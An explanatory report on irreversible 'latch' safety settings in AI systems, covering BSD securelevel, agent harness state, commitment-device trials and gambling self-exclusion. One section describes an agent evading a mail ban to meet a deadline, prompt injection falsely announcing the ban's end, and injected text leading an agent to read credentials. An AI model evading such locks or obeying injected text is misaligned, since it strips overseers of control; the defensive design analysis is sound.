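# One-way safety settings in AI systems: when they help and whether they resist circumvention

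## What a one-way safety setting is

A one-way safety setting is a control that anyone with access can switch to the safer state but nobody can switch back within its scope. Software engineers have built such controls into operating systems for decades. The emergency-stop button on a factory machine works similarly, staying in until somebody resets it. This report calls such a setting a "latch", after the door fitting that closes with a push but does not open the same way.

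Latches can now also be used in AI systems, including chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Unlike with a factory machine, people can easily move the work to an unlatched chat or copy. A user can leave a latched chat and open a new one within seconds, and an operator can restart an agent, restore it from a saved state or run ten copies of it. A latch may therefore work as its designer intended and still achieve nothing.

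### Two states and four choices

A latch has two states, open and set. One kind of event, the trigger, moves it from open to set. Later triggers change nothing, and no event within the latch's scope moves it back. Written as a rule of logic, with 0 for open and 1 for set:

new state = old state OR trigger

Once the old state is 1, the result is 1 whatever the next input may be.

A designer has four things to decide before this rule becomes a working control:

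- **Trigger:** the event or choice that sets the latch, such as a user's command, a company policy or an alarm from monitoring software. A trigger that fires too easily produces false locks, which are latches set although nothing was wrong.
- **Scope:** what the latch covers, for example one chat, one agent run, one account or one device.
- **Storage:** the file, database or piece of memory that holds the 1. Whoever can write to that place can undo the latch, and whatever wipes that place wipes the latch as well.
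- **Release:** the procedure by which someone with authority lifts the latch. A designer may leave it out, but then every false lock lasts as long as the scope does.

Three more familiar controls resemble a latch on the way in and differ on the way out.

| Control | Goes to the safer state when | Comes back when |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary toggle | someone switches it on | someone switches it off |
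| Timed lock | someone starts it | the clock runs out |
| Fading risk score | events push the score up to a threshold | enough quiet time has passed |
| Latch | the trigger occurs | someone with authority releases it, or the scope ends |

The fading score is the easiest to mistake for a latch, since it also reacts to events and resists immediate reversal. Suppose that a score halves every hour and that the system blocks outgoing mail while the score is 10 or more. An event worth 80 points then blocks mail for three hours, and an event twice as serious, worth 160, adds only one hour. Anyone can clear the block by waiting and avoiding further events. The same is true of a timed lock, where the length of the wait is known from the start. A wait may be enough to stop a person from acting on impulse at the end of a long day, but it does very little to stop a program that loses nothing by sitting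 idle for a week.

A toggle and a latch can give the same protection at any given moment, but only the toggle can be switched back. Linux offers both in a setting that determines whether ordinary users may load small programs into the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and everything else running on the machine. According to the Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/*, the values 1 and 2 both forbid this. An administrator who chose 2 can later write 0 to allow it again, but one who chose 1 cannot clear the setting "from the running kernel anymore".

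### The BSD securelevel

The clearest example of a one-way setting in ordinary computing is the securelevel in the BSD family of operating systems, mainly FreeBSD, OpenBSD and NetBSD. Like other Unix systems, they have a superuser, an account that can normally do anything. The securelevel is a number in the kernel that limits even the superuser. According to the *security* manual page, which FreeBSD shares with its research offshoot CheriBSD, any superuser process can raise the level, but "no process can lower it".

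FreeBSD has five levels, from −1 to 3. At −1 and 0 the restrictions are off. At level 1 nobody can load new code into the kernel, write directly to its memory or clear the flag that marks a system file as unchangeable. Level 2 also bans writing to disks except through the file system and limits clock changes to one second. Level 3 also freezes the firewall rules. Each step works as a separate two-state latch. For example, the system either has reached at least level 2 or has not yet done so. NetBSD's *secmodel_securelevel* documents a function that treats levels this way, taking a threshold from other parts of the kernel and returning true or false.

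A one-way setting cannot be reversed because the person trying to reverse it might be an intruder. OpenBSD's developers describe the highest level of *securelevel* as "a last line of defence should the superuser account be compromised". A kernel cannot tell the real administrator from an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account, since both issue the same commands with the same privileges. Any command that let the administrator lower the level would also let the intruder do so. The developers therefore removed the command for both, which inconveniences the real administrator.

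That inconvenience is a reboot. The level of a running system cannot be lowered because, as FreeBSD's FAQ chapter *Security* explains, "this would defeat its purpose". Of the four choices, the trigger is a startup script or a superuser's command, and the scope is one kernel from one boot to the next. The current level is stored in the kernel's memory, and the level for the next boot is stored in a startup configuration file on disk. The release is for an administrator to edit that file and reboot the machine, which then starts from the configured level.

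A one-way setting can also apply to only part of a machine. FreeBSD lets an administrator divide a system into "jails", sealed compartments with their own processes, and FreeBSD's *init* describes a separate securelevel for each. A jail can run at a higher level than its host, so restrictions that are irreversible inside the jail don't affect the host. Switching the whole machine into single-user mode, which administrators use for repairs, does not lower its securelevel.

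OpenBSD and NetBSD instead let one process, init, lower the level. Init is the first process to start and launches all the others. This makes it a target, so NetBSD prevents other programs from attaching a debugger to it. The debugger inside OpenBSD's kernel poses a similar risk because it can alter the securelevel directly. Administrators can switch off access to that debugger, and from level 1 upwards they cannot switch it back on, so a second one-way setting helps protect the securelevel.

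This protection begins only when the level rises, which on FreeBSD happens late in the startup sequence. An intruder who can change any file that the machine runs before then can execute code while the restrictions are still off. NetBSD's developers therefore tell administrators to protect every program that runs at level 0, including shell scripts and the kernel, along with its data and configuration. The FreeBSD FAQ warns that securelevel more often than not "provides a false sense of security", and that protecting every startup file would make maintenance "a nightmare" because the machine would have to be taken down for each change to a configuration file.

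A one-way setting is therefore irreversible only within some scope. The FreeBSD level is irreversible until the next boot, for processes on that kernel, provided that nobody has tampered with the startup files. Every latch sits inside a larger system that can reset it, and a description of the latch is incomplete without that system. For an AI system, the events that correspond to a reboot are far more frequent, and several happen without anyone deciding to trigger them.

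### An office assistant and its parts

Suppose an AI office assistant reads an employee's files and mail, drafts replies and sends them. At 10 a.m., before a delicate negotiation with a supplier, the employee types that it should send nothing outside the company from now on. Whether that rule still applies at 5 p.m. depends on where the instruction was stored.

The rule first went into the **context**, the text that the language model can see when it produces its next output. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares this to working memory. The rule is now one sentence among many others from emails, drafts, search results and earlier requests.

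The model produces only text. The **harness** is the ordinary software around it that assembles the model's input, stores its state and runs its tools. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right systems. When the assistant sends an email, the model writes a request and the harness passes it to the mail server. The harness could also store a value of its own, such as "outside mail: off", and discard the request instead.

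A **session** is one continuous conversation or agent run, together with its state. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* explains that, in the company's software for building agents, a session contains the user's prompt and every tool call, result and response. The software writes all of this to disk so that the user can return later or branch off in a new direction. A session can be much longer than the context. *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps the two strictly separate. Its session is a log that the harness only adds to, and the harness selects which parts of the log go into the context.

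By two o'clock the conversation has outgrown the context, so the software replaces the older turns with a summary, a process called **compaction**. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model itself writes the summary. Anthropic advises developers to supply their own summarizing instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. The ten o'clock rule is among the older turns. If the summary mentions the negotiation and the three finished drafts but not the rule, the model continues without it, even if a complete log exists elsewhere. An employee can't always check the summary for the rule. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a form of compaction whose result is encrypted and, in the company's words, "not intended to be human-interpretable".

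At three the assistant crashes, and a technician restores a **checkpoint**, a saved state from which an agent run can resume. LangGraph, a software library for building agents, saves one after each step, according to LangChain, the company behind it. If the technician picks the checkpoint from five minutes to ten, before the assistant received the rule, the restored assistant works perfectly but doesn't have it. LangChain distinguishes checkpoints, which belong to a single conversation, from a separate store for information that should carry over between conversations, such as a user's preferences. It also warns that checkpoints held only in a computer's working memory disappear when the process restarts. How long the rule lasts therefore depends on a storage decision that a developer probably made for other reasons.

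At four the employee asks for price quotes from twelve firms, and the assistant hands the job to a **sub-agent**, a separate agent instance that takes on part of the work. In Anthropic's software, a sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation. The main agent passes it only a prompt written for the task, and a prompt asking for twelve quotes might not mention a ban on outside mail. A "fork", a sub-agent that copies the conversation so far, would receive whatever is still in the parent's context. Anthropic notes that the built-in sub-agents in Claude Code, its coding agent, inherit the parent conversation's permission rules. A ban that the employee had entered as a permission rule would therefore have reached such a sub-agent, but a ban stated only in the chat would not have reached it unless the main agent repeated it in the prompt.

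New chats, restarts, restored checkpoints and sub-agents are all forms of re-instantiation. Each starts a fresh copy of the system, which may lack the latch. Compaction can also remove the latch in the middle of a session, although it does not start a fresh copy.

The employee's sentence is not strictly a latch, because the employee can withdraw it by typing another sentence, and the model may misread or disregard it. In its advice on how to stop Claude from starting too many sub-agents, Anthropic says that an instruction "only steers Claude", whereas the software enforces its numerical limits however the model decides to delegate. The ban on outside mail becomes a latch once something other than the model's reading of a sentence blocks the mail.

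### Who wants it undone

A latch is only ever tested by somebody who wants it open, and the design depends on who that is.

The person a one-way setting restrains may be the employee who set it. Suppose a supplier sends an insulting offer at six in the evening, and the employee wants to answer at once, but the rule prevents it. Because the employee made the rule, the employee also has the authority to lift it, and a design that withheld that authority permanently would be hard to defend. The setting could instead delay the release until the next morning or require a colleague's agreement. The employee could still write from a private phone, so the setting helps, if at all, by making the workaround take longer than the mood lasts. An arrangement by which people restrict their own later choices is called a commitment device.

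Suppose the company's lawyers imposed the ban during a takeover. The employee never agreed to it, may think it foolish, and has weeks to look for a way around it, such as a new chat, a second account or a colleague's assistant. A delay before release would accomplish little, because the employee would request the release on the first day and wait. The ban has to apply to the person instead of the chat, and someone else has to control the release. The employee needs to be able to reach whoever controls it, because people will sometimes impose latches by mistake. A user whose chat Claude has ended on its own initiative is in the same position as this employee.

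The agent itself may also try to get around the ban. If an assistant has been told to close the deal by Friday and the ban stands in the way, it may look for a workaround even though neither the employee nor the developer means any harm. Outsiders can also try to get past the ban through prompt injection, which means planting text in an email or a web page so that the model treats it as an instruction. A planted sentence saying that the ban has ended reaches the model through the same context as the employee's real instructions. If the model can lift the ban based on its own judgement of such a sentence, an attacker can remove the ban by writing a convincing enough one.

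Anthropic's engineers faced this problem with access credentials in an early version of their agent service. The code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected text "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". With those credentials, an attacker could have started new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered issuing credentials with narrower powers, but saw that this relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Instead, they moved the credentials to a place that the model's code cannot reach. If a latch is meant to guard against an agent, its state should likewise be stored where neither the model nor any tool it can operate can write to it.

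These designs are not interchangeable. An overnight delay suits the employee who set the rule but barely hinders an agent, which loses nothing by waiting. A release that only an administrator can perform is out of the agent's reach, but it would be a heavy burden on someone who only wanted help getting through one difficult afternoon.

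## When binding oneself in advance helps

The employee in the example thinks at ten in the morning that an angry reply to the supplier would be a mistake, but wants to send one at six in the evening. Economists explain many such reversals by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes, which can make a choice that looked bad a day earlier look good once it is available. People who expect this to happen have a reason to remove the choice in advance. For about twenty years, economists have run field trials that let people do this with savings accounts, cigarettes, gym visits and phones. None of the trials described here involved an AI assistant, so their usefulness to a designer depends on why their locks worked.

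### A temptation in numbers

The standard model of present bias, which goes back to the economist David Laibson's 1997 work, adds one number, β (beta), to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. A person counts whatever happens now in full and multiplies everything that happens later by β, which is usually between 0 and 1.

The figures in this example are invented. Sending the angry reply brings 10 units of satisfaction now and causes 12 units of harm later, when the supplier withdraws a discount and somebody has to apologize. The net harm is 2 units. The employee's β is 0.7.

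| When the employee judges the reply | Satisfaction counts as | Later cost counts as | Reply looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning, with both still to come | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 | −1.4 |
| In the evening, at the keyboard | 10 | 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 | +1.6 |

A lock changes the evening decision only if the easiest way around it takes more than 1.6 in effort. If pasting the draft into a new chat takes only 0.5, the employee will do that, and the lock will have added 0.5 in effort to a harm of 2. Strengthening the lock on the old chat would not help, since the employee can bypass it. Immediate effort counts in full, while a penalty that arrives next month counts at 0.7 and would have to exceed about 2.3 to deter the employee.

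Even a lock that can't be bypassed can do more harm than good, because on some evenings the employee has a good reason to write. Suppose that with probability q the message is legitimate, bringing a benefit of 10 now and no harm later. The lock prevents a net loss of 2 on bad evenings but forfeits the benefit of 10 on good ones. It helps on average only if 2(1 − q) > 10q, or q < 1/6, so an employee with a good reason to write on one evening in five is better off without it.

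Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found a similar limit in a more general model of gym visits. In one of their examples, the effort of a visit is equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum. If the effort exceeds the benefit at least 20 percent of the time, nobody who estimates their own β at 0.8 or higher wants any penalty for staying away.

A lock that opens after a wait can do better than one that never opens. Suppose the employee can ask for release and gets it 20 minutes later. If the temptation applies only to acting immediately, the employee values the delayed angry reply at −1.4, as in the morning, rather than +1.6, as in the evening, and no longer thinks it worth asking for release to send it. A legitimate message still seems worth 7, so the employee waits and sends it. If waiting causes a loss of 1, the lock is worthwhile when 2(1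 − q) > q, or q < 2/3. This gain depends entirely on the temptation fading within 20 minutes.

The arithmetic also assumes that people know their own β, but many do not. In lecture slides on commitment, Laibson (2018) says that people who are unaware of their bias would, other things equal, never choose to bind themselves. Carrera and colleagues estimated that their gym members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84. With those values in the illustration, the employee would expect the evening's temptation to be −0.08, meaning none at all, but would then face one of 3.4.

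People who are only partly aware of the problem can end up worse off than people who ignore it. An employee who believes in a β of 0.8 expects a temptation of 0.4 and might think an obstacle that imposes a loss of 0.5 is enough. In the evening the real temptation is 1.6, so the employee accepts the loss of 0.5 and sends the reply anyway. The total loss is 2.5, compared with 2 without a lock.

### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

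In their review *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) call a commitment device hard if failure has real economic consequences and soft if the consequences are mainly psychological, with many degrees between. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed payment is hard, while an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft. By this measure, a one-way safety setting that the user cannot get around is as hard as a device can be, because it removes the choice. If the user can open a chat without the setting in one click, it is not much harder than the labelled account.

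In the best-known trial of a hard commitment device, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 randomly chosen clients of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount the client had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only advantage, and 202 clients opened one. The contract allowed early release for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, with documentation, but no client requested it in the first six months.

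After a year, average balances at the bank had risen by 411 pesos more among clients assigned to the offer than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81 percent of clients' earlier average balance. But half of the accounts never received a deposit after the opening one, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year. Another group had received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. The difference in average balances between this group and the offer group was not statistically significant, although clients in the offer group were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

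Ashraf and colleagues knew that clients could get around their lock. A client saving toward a target amount could borrow the missing sum for five minutes, deposit it and withdraw everything. Most clients also bought a metal box to which only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the borrowing trick. In terms of the model, either the workaround was more trouble than the temptation was worth or people did not think of it.

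Unlike savers, who only had to leave money alone, smokers have to resist a physical addiction. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes another Philippine trial, which recruited 2,000 smokers and offered 781 of them a deposit contract. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back; if they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Eighty-three people (11 percent) signed. Convenience mattered a good deal: about 12 percent signed when a bank employee would collect deposits weekly, compared with about 4 percent when they would have to visit a branch.

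Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. Smokers could game this test because they knew the date up to four weeks ahead and could pass after only a few days without smoking. The researchers therefore put more weight on a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake. The offer still raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 points, depending on the assumptions about people who missed the test. That is a large relative effect, since only around one in ten smokers in this population quits within a year. The result suggests that a temporary lock can have a lasting effect if it holds long enough to break a habit.

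Yet 66 percent of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues point out that these clients had usually risked less, making about seven deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed. Some also reported smoking less, and an earnest attempt that fails may make a later one more likely to succeed. These are reasonable defences, but they don't settle whether the contract helped the typical signer.

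### Phone limits, the nearest case to an AI assistant

Phones resemble AI assistants more closely than bank accounts do, because the temptation and the lock are in the same device and people encounter both many times a day. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an Android app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen 60 percent could also set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people who reached a limit could not loosen it that day.

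The researchers also varied what happened when participants reached their time limit. Some could extend their time at once, others only after two, five or 20 minutes, and a fifth group not at all. Anyone could give up limits permanently, and about 4 percent did.

Over twelve weeks, access to the limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the function for three weeks. The effect declined only slightly over time, so novelty is unlikely to explain it. The researchers estimate from the whole experiment that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

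Two features of the trial limit what it can show about workarounds. Participants had to be people who regularly used only one smartphone, which largely ruled out the most obvious workaround, switching to a second phone. The app also recorded only phone use, so the 22 minutes exclude any browsing that moved to a laptop. The trial does show that a lock with a delayed release can change behaviour on the device it covers, among people who find that device convenient to use.

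The trial's surveys also asked people for their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that 89 percent of those with access used the function at least once. They contrast this with the limits built into most phones and platforms, which are often buried in settings menus and which few people use. They expect the trial's limits would have had a smaller effect without the guided setup. So a chatbot maker that quietly adds a latch to a settings page should not count on an effect close to 16 percent.

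Some limits may even increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, from the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes a series of short experiments in which people who set themselves a time limit consistently spent more time on the activity, except that those who set very low limits, of 10 to 40 seconds, spent less time than a group with no limit. This may be because people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. A latch that bans an action outright leaves no allowance, so this problem mainly affects designs with quotas, such as a cap on late-night messages.

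### How strict a lock people will use

A stricter commitment holds better once made, but fewer people may make it, and those who do may commit less. Karlan and Linden (2025), in *Loose knots*, tested this in 136 Ugandan primary schools, using a programme that let pupils of roughly 12 to 14 save towards school expenses. In 39 schools, pupils received their savings after the end of term as a voucher for educational goods. In another 39, they received cash, which they could spend on anything, although the organizers held a small market for school supplies at the school the same day. The remaining 58 schools had no savings programme.

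Pupils deposited more when they would get cash rather than vouchers. In schools that offered cash and where parents had also attended an information meeting, families spent more on supplies and test scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations, an effect as large as that of many programmes that work on teaching directly. Vouchers did not produce these improvements. Neither cash nor vouchers affected attendance or enrolment.

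Both accounts locked the money away until the term was over, and the cash version was weaker only in leaving the final purchase free. The result therefore does not show that soft commitments work better in general. Karlan and Linden cite two American trials in which stricter commitments did better. In one, restricting withdrawals raised savings more than a non-binding pledge did, and in the other the account with the harshest penalty for early withdrawal attracted more deposits. They conclude that researchers should compare particular features of a lock instead of "soft" and "hard" as such.

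One such feature is who holds the key. J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021), a bulletin from a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, reviews 21 savings products, including two kinds of metal box for health savings in Kenya. When savers kept the key, 74 percent of those offered a box used it. When a charity's employee held the key, 65 percent did. Only the first kind of box was meant to cover emergencies, so the key may not explain the whole gap. About 12 percent of those offered the stricter box later asked the charity to keep holding the key, so a minority valued having someone else control access to their savings.

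The trials do not show how much strictness is best. Allcott and colleagues describe the same trade-off for phones: people may regret a limit they cannot relax and abandon the tool, while a limit they can relax at once restrains them very little. They favour a short delay because, as in the model, people are less tempted when deciding whether to use an app some minutes from now. But the 22-minute reduction is an average across all five versions, including the one people could override at once. In 2026 the researchers still called the right amount of friction an open question.

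### The case against

The critics accept that commitment devices change average behaviour. They doubt that the people who choose them are the ones who benefit.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Half were offered an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a default penalty they chose themselves. Of those offered the account, 27 percent signed up, and average bank savings among everyone offered it rose by 429 pesos relative to the control group. This was nearly three times the effect of an account that locked withdrawals but required no deposits, modelled on one tested by Ashraf and colleagues. However, 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and paid 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

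John's preferred explanation for this pattern is that clients who defaulted had chosen penalties too small to overcome their reluctance, like the employee who puts up an obstacle of 0.5 against a temptation of 1.6. Bad luck does not explain the pattern well, because illness or a lost job would have interrupted savings plans at all stages, but most clients either completed the plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. People who were more aware of their bias were less likely to sign, but those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

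John also compiled the results of earlier trials and found that often well under half of the participants kept to what they had signed. The comparison excludes designs that remove the tempting option rather than penalize it, because people follow through on those automatically. A latch is meant to remove the option, but if the user can open an unlatched chat, it only imposes a penalty, probably a smaller one than losing a day's wage.

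Carrera and colleagues went further and questioned whether demand for commitment shows any need for it. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Nobody could earn more by choosing the conditional $80, so the only sensible reason to choose it was to put pressure on oneself. Even so, 64 percent chose it for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16. The contract also had a considerable effect on attendance, as members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition made an average of 3.51 more visits.

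The researchers then offered the same people $80 on condition that they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, and about half of those who took a contract to attend more also took one to attend less, a combination that no plan for self-improvement calls for. Some people may say yes to offers by default or assume that a researcher's offer must be worth something, and others may misjudge an unfamiliar contract. When few people want a contract, such mistakes raise the number who accept it. If 5 percent want it and one choice in ten is a mistake, 14 percent will take it: 4.5 percent who want it and choose correctly, and 9.5 percent who don't want it and choose wrongly.

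Another part of the experiment supports this reading. The researchers gave some members their own attendance records and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come. These members became more realistic about their self-control, and fewer of them wanted a contract to attend more. The researchers estimated that the average person who took a contract lost between $7.91 and $18.69 in long-run welfare, depending on the number of visits, even though the contracts made people exercise more. Paying everybody a small amount for each visit would have raised attendance just as much, and more efficiently.

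A more basic objection is that a person's earlier judgement may be no better than the later one. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner called Rachel who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile run. If the contract keeps her running, it benefits her only if she judged the costs and benefits correctly at the start. She may judge them better during the run, since she can feel her knee and had perhaps forgotten how much such runs hurt. Her change of mind does not show which judgement was mistaken. Similarly, the employee at six in the evening may be angry, or may have just learned that the supplier's offer expires at seven.

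### What the defenders answer

Allcott and colleagues reply to the gym study with three reasons why its criticism applies less to phone limits. First, the gym members chose only once, about a kind of contract they had never seen, whereas the phone users set their limits repeatedly and kept them for twelve weeks. Second, another measure of perceived self-control problems gave even larger estimates. It was based on how much people valued a payment for using their phones less, the kind of measure that Carrera and colleagues themselves prefer. Third, the people who used the limits most also showed more signs of self-control problems on other measures, a link largely missing at the gym.

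The first reply matters most for anyone designing a one-way setting. A person who has run into a limit on thirty evenings and still keeps it knows its drawbacks. Carrera and colleagues mention a trial that fits this view, in which data-entry workers' demand for commitment matched their actual inconsistency only after they had tried the contracts several times. They also acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for other behaviours or types of contract.

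The kind of loss also differs. Someone who fails under a deposit or penalty contract loses money too, and most of the harm in the savings, smoking and gym trials takes this form. A phone limit or a latch takes no money, but it blocks some legitimate uses, and people spend time getting round it. A workable release can reduce the number of legitimate uses blocked. A badly chosen latch is therefore less damaging than a badly chosen deposit contract, but that does not make it useful, and Rachel's problem remains whatever the form of the lock.

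People differ widely in how much help they need. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22 percent of their participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They take this as a reason to offer tools that people can choose for themselves instead of imposing one restriction on everyone.

### From phone limits to a locked assistant

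The phone trial is the best available guide for people who lock an AI assistant for their own later good. It supports offering the lock at a calm moment, asking the person what it is for, and delaying any changes to it. An employee who tends to write angry mail in the evening could block outgoing mail from six o'clock, with a release the next morning or after 20 minutes. The right delay depends on how long the anger lasts, which the employee can find out by trying. A documented exception for emergencies, like the one in the Philippine savings accounts, would cover messages that cannot wait.

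Such a lock should be broad enough to block the easiest workaround. If the user can start a new chat in a few seconds, a lock on one chat is a soft commitment, however firmly the software enforces it. It may still help someone who mainly needs a reminder. For stronger temptations, the lock has to cover the account, or at least every chat from which the assistant can send mail.

The gym results suggest that if 60 percent of users switch on a latch when a chatbot first offers it, the developer has learned little about how many needed it. The developer would learn more from how many users set it again after it has stopped them once from doing something they wanted to do, and from whether the behaviour they were worried about then declined across all their chats.

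This evidence applies much less to locks that one person imposes on another. Bryan and colleagues do not count arrangements meant to control other people as commitment devices, and the trials measured the effects of offers that people were free to refuse. The people who accepted were also not typical. Among smokers who signed the deposit contract, 74 percent had said beforehand that they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined. For children, a parent's control takes the place of a commitment. Allcott and colleagues studied only adults, and suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them and so may have little wish to bind themselves.

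Suppose, in the illustration, that the company bans the mail and would bear the whole later loss of 12. The reply is then worth 10 to the employee in the evening and still looks worth 7 in the morning, so the employee still wants to send it after a night's sleep. To hold, the lock must now make even the easiest way round it take effort worth more than 10 to the employee, where 1.6 was enough before. The company also has no reason of its own to stop at q = 1/6. It avoids a loss of 12 whenever the lock stops a harmful message, and if the employee alone bears the loss of a legitimate one, even a lock that is usually wrong looks worthwhile to the company. This is another reason the employee must be able to reach whoever controls the release.

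AI agents lose nothing by waiting, so the psychological findings do not apply to them, and an agent's willingness to accept a lock is not evidence that the lock suits it. John's remark about designs that remove the tempting option does apply, because it does not depend on psychology. If every route to the outgoing mail is closed, the agent cannot send it, however much it values doing so. But the agent may need only one extra command to use a route that was left open.

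## How people get around locks they chose or were given

Researchers have seen people respond to very different locks in the same three ways: they go elsewhere, wait for the lock to end, or loosen the rule. An employee whose outgoing mail is locked, for example, can write from a private account, wait, or change the setting if the software allows it. The best records come from national registers that bar people from gambling, breath-test devices that stop a car from starting, and a browser tool for spending less time on websites. People who are on a gambling register or whose car has a breath-test device cannot loosen the rule themselves, so they mostly go elsewhere or wait, whereas users of the browser tool could loosen it every time they opened a website.

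### Gambling registers and the operators outside them

Sweden opened Spelpaus, a national self-exclusion register, in January 2019. People sign up for one, three, six or twelve months and cannot cancel before the term ends, which makes it a timed lock. The gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, reports in its *Årsredovisning 2025* that the register covered 134,484 people in 2025. Every online operator with a Swedish licence has to check log-ins against the register, but unlicensed foreign websites do not. The register also leaves out a few legal forms of gambling, such as lottery tickets from a grocery store.

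*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Of the 133 Spelpaus users who answered whether they had gambled during an exclusion, 65 (49 percent) said they had. A similar survey two years earlier, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020), found 38 percent. That survey covered only people who had gambled online at least ten times in a year, so the two figures do not establish a rise.

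Some of the 65 may not have evaded their exclusion, since buying a lottery ticket in a shop also counted as gambling. But 40 of them had played online casino games, which a licensed operator would have refused them. So about 30 percent of the self-excluded had almost certainly used an operator outside the scheme or another person's login. The survey asked only whether people had ever gambled while excluded, so the figures don't show how often they did it.

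The Swedish Gambling Authority (2023) got similar results from a survey of 607 current and former registrants, reached mainly through the websites of helplines and public agencies. It found that 41 percent had gambled while excluded, and estimated that 37 percent of all respondents had probably used unlicensed operators. Among those who had registered because they had trouble limiting their gambling or because someone close to them wanted it, 53 percent had gambled while excluded.

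British figures are much lower. Gamstop, the national register for online gambling, offers terms of six months, one year or five years, and all operators with a British licence have had to use it since 2020. Clifford, Theobald and Arora (2021) surveyed about 1,700 registrants for *Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme*, a study that Gamstop commissioned, and 10 percent reported using unlicensed sites. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos ran another survey of registrants. According to Gamstop, 75 percent of respondents no longer gambled online and 8 percent had used unlicensed or illegal operators. But only 4,651 of the 175,000 people invited took part, and those who had gone back to gambling may have been less willing to respond.

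The Swedish and British numbers are not a fair comparison of the two registers, because the surveys covered different groups of people and used different questions. A disagreement in Britain shows how much such differences matter. In a 2025 newsletter, Gamstop contrasted its 8 percent with a survey by a group called Deal Me Out. That survey covered 100 people who had used unlicensed sites and had experienced gambling addiction, and 67 percent of them were using the sites to get around the register. Gamstop answered that its own sample was far larger, but the two surveys measured different things. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 registrants use unlicensed sites, and so do 40 people who never registered. Then 8 percent of registrants evade the lock, and 67 percent of the sites' customers are evaders. A designer needs the first percentage to judge whether a lock holds, while anyone deciding whether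 to act against the sites needs the second.

Some registrants would also have used unlicensed sites even if they had not been locked out. Britain's Gambling Commission surveyed 2,046 people, and about 10 percent said they had knowingly used an unlicensed site at some point. In Sweden, Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) reports the reasons given by 53 people who had last gambled with an unlicensed operator. The most common specific reason was exclusion through Spelpaus, but only about seven people (13 percent) gave it.

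People who want to get around the register can easily gamble elsewhere. Participants in focus groups for the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* found sites outside the scheme with an ordinary web search. Some operators then pursued them with emails and phone calls, advertising that they were not part of Gamstop. A lock on a profitable activity therefore creates a market for ways around it, aimed at the people who most need the lock.

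### Waiting for the lock to end

One woman in the Gambling Commission's report had only two months of her exclusion left, but she wanted to gamble right then, so she looked for another site and one was available. Others wait for the exclusion to end. A respondent to the Swedish regulator's survey reported losing 1.4 million, including money for a house and a company, on the day the exclusion expired.

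Most British registrants seem to worry more about the lock ending than about it lasting. Clifford and colleagues found that 71 percent had chosen five years, the longest term on offer, and that 46 percent of answers to a question about term lengths favoured longer terms. Some people found it stressful to know their exclusion would run out. In December 2024 Gamstop added a five-year exclusion that renews automatically.

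People do not always return to their old habit when an exclusion ends. *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* reports that gambling problems had decreased among people who regained access after excluding themselves, and that the improvement was still present six and twelve months later. The study compared people who watched a tutorial with people who did not, but both groups had been through an exclusion, so some of the improvement might have happened without the lock.

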